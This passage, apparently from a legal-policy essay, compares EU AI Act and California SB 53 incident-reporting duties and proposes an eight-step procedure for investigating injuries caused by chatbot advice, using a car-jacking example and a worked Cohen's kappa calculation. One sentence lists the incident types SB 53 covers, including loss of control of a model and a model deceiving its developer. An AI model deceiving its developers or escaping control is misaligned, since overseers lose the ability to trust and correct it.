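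The directive does not help with ordinary negligence claims. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have added disclosure duties and a presumption of causation for those claims, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Reporting serious incidents

Disclosure helps people who already suspect that a chatbot contributed to an injury. Reporting duties could alert the authorities earlier, but the main European and Californian rules cover few injuries caused by advice.

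| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | The car owner's injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, including death and serious harm to health | Usually 15 days, or 10 for a death | Not covered, because the chatbot is not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Possibly covered, if the harm is serious enough |
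| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Not covered |

Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". This threshold is far below "more likely than not", and for a death, suspicion is enough. The deadlines in the table run from the day the provider learns of the incident, so it cannot wait to finish its investigation. The Act also covers incidents that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so a provider could not avoid reporting merely because a user or doctor made the final decision.

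Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the provider carries out the first investigation, and the Article gives the injured person no right to see the report. Because the duty depends on the system being classified as high-risk, it will have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

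Article 55 is more relevant to ordinary chatbots because it applies to the underlying model whatever the user asked. It sets no fixed reporting deadline, but a voluntary code of practice adds some, including ten days for a death. The article is least useful for small injuries, where a developer may see only that a user stopped writing.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at catastrophes and covers four kinds of incident: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The deaths of Sam Nelson and Bowen Wan would almost certainly fall outside all four, and a hundred similar deaths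 in separate conversations probably would too. The public also cannot obtain individual incident reports through California's public records law.

### A procedure for investigating advice

The following steps suit a death or a series of similar injuries. A crushed hand would rarely justify an inquiry on the scale of Überlingen, so for a single claim like that, a court or the two sides could use a shorter version. An independent investigator should direct the investigation. American federal judges can appoint such an expert themselves, although they seldom do.

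1. Preserve the evidence. The developer stops deletion and stores the model version, while the user keeps the phone, the equipment and anything else involved in the injury.
2. Reconstruct the advice as the user saw it, including earlier answers and warnings. Both sides should agree on this text before they argue about its meaning.
3. Establish uptake for each instruction separately, starting with evidence of what the user already planned. Mark an entry "unknown" where the evidence runs out.
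4. Fix the baselines before looking at any results. The investigator writes down which alternatives to compare, what counts as a wrong answer and how many replays to run, and deposits the plan with somebody neutral.
5. Replay the conversation on the preserved model, or state plainly that only a successor was available. Report every run, including those that favour neither side.
6. Have at least two outsiders code the log by a published rule. They should work separately, without knowing who is paying or, where possible, how the incident ended.
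7. Report ranges, and name the assumption that changes the result most.
8. State the causal finding separately from any judgment of fault.

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because an investigator who knows the results can choose a baseline that favors one side, even without meaning to. An unexpected discovery may justify a new test, but the report should identify that test as a later addition.

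Coding needs a rule precise enough for strangers to apply. "Did the chatbot encourage the user?" is too vague. "Did the reply recommend contacting a doctor before the next dose?" is much better. The investigator should also report how far the coders agreed after allowing for chance, for which a common measure is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

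Suppose two coders apply the rule about doctors to 200 replies. Both answer yes for 30 replies and no for 150, and they disagree about the other 20, with each coder answering yes for ten. They agree on 90% of the replies, but because each coder answered yes for only 20%, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. That is reasonable agreement, but the investigator should publish the 20 disputed replies and check whether the conclusion depends on them.

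In the car case, the owner would keep the jack and leave the car unrepaired until an engineer had examined the sill. The log would show the wrong jacking point the model gave and its instruction about stands. The owner's opening question and any record of earlier repairs would help show whether they used that point because of the answer. Before starting the replays, the investigator would choose sound advice as the main baseline and the next-best source as a secondary one. Coding would take only minutes because there is one answer to classify.

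If the engineer could not tell whether the sill had buckled, the investigator would have to rely on the slip rates. With the invented figures used earlier, the causal finding might read:

"The owner put the jack at the wrong point because of the chatbot's answer. A correct answer would probably have prevented the injury (estimated probability 0.68 to 0.94). Jack stands would probably have prevented it too. The evidence does not establish whether the owner was worse off than they would have been without the chatbot (estimated probability 0.36 to 0.79). The first estimate depends most on how often cars slip from each jacking point, and the second on where the owner would have put the jack without advice."

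A separate part would list the facts relevant to fault, such as the company's testing, any earlier complaints, the wording and position of the instruction about stands, and what the owner knew about the danger. It would leave the percentages of fault to the court.
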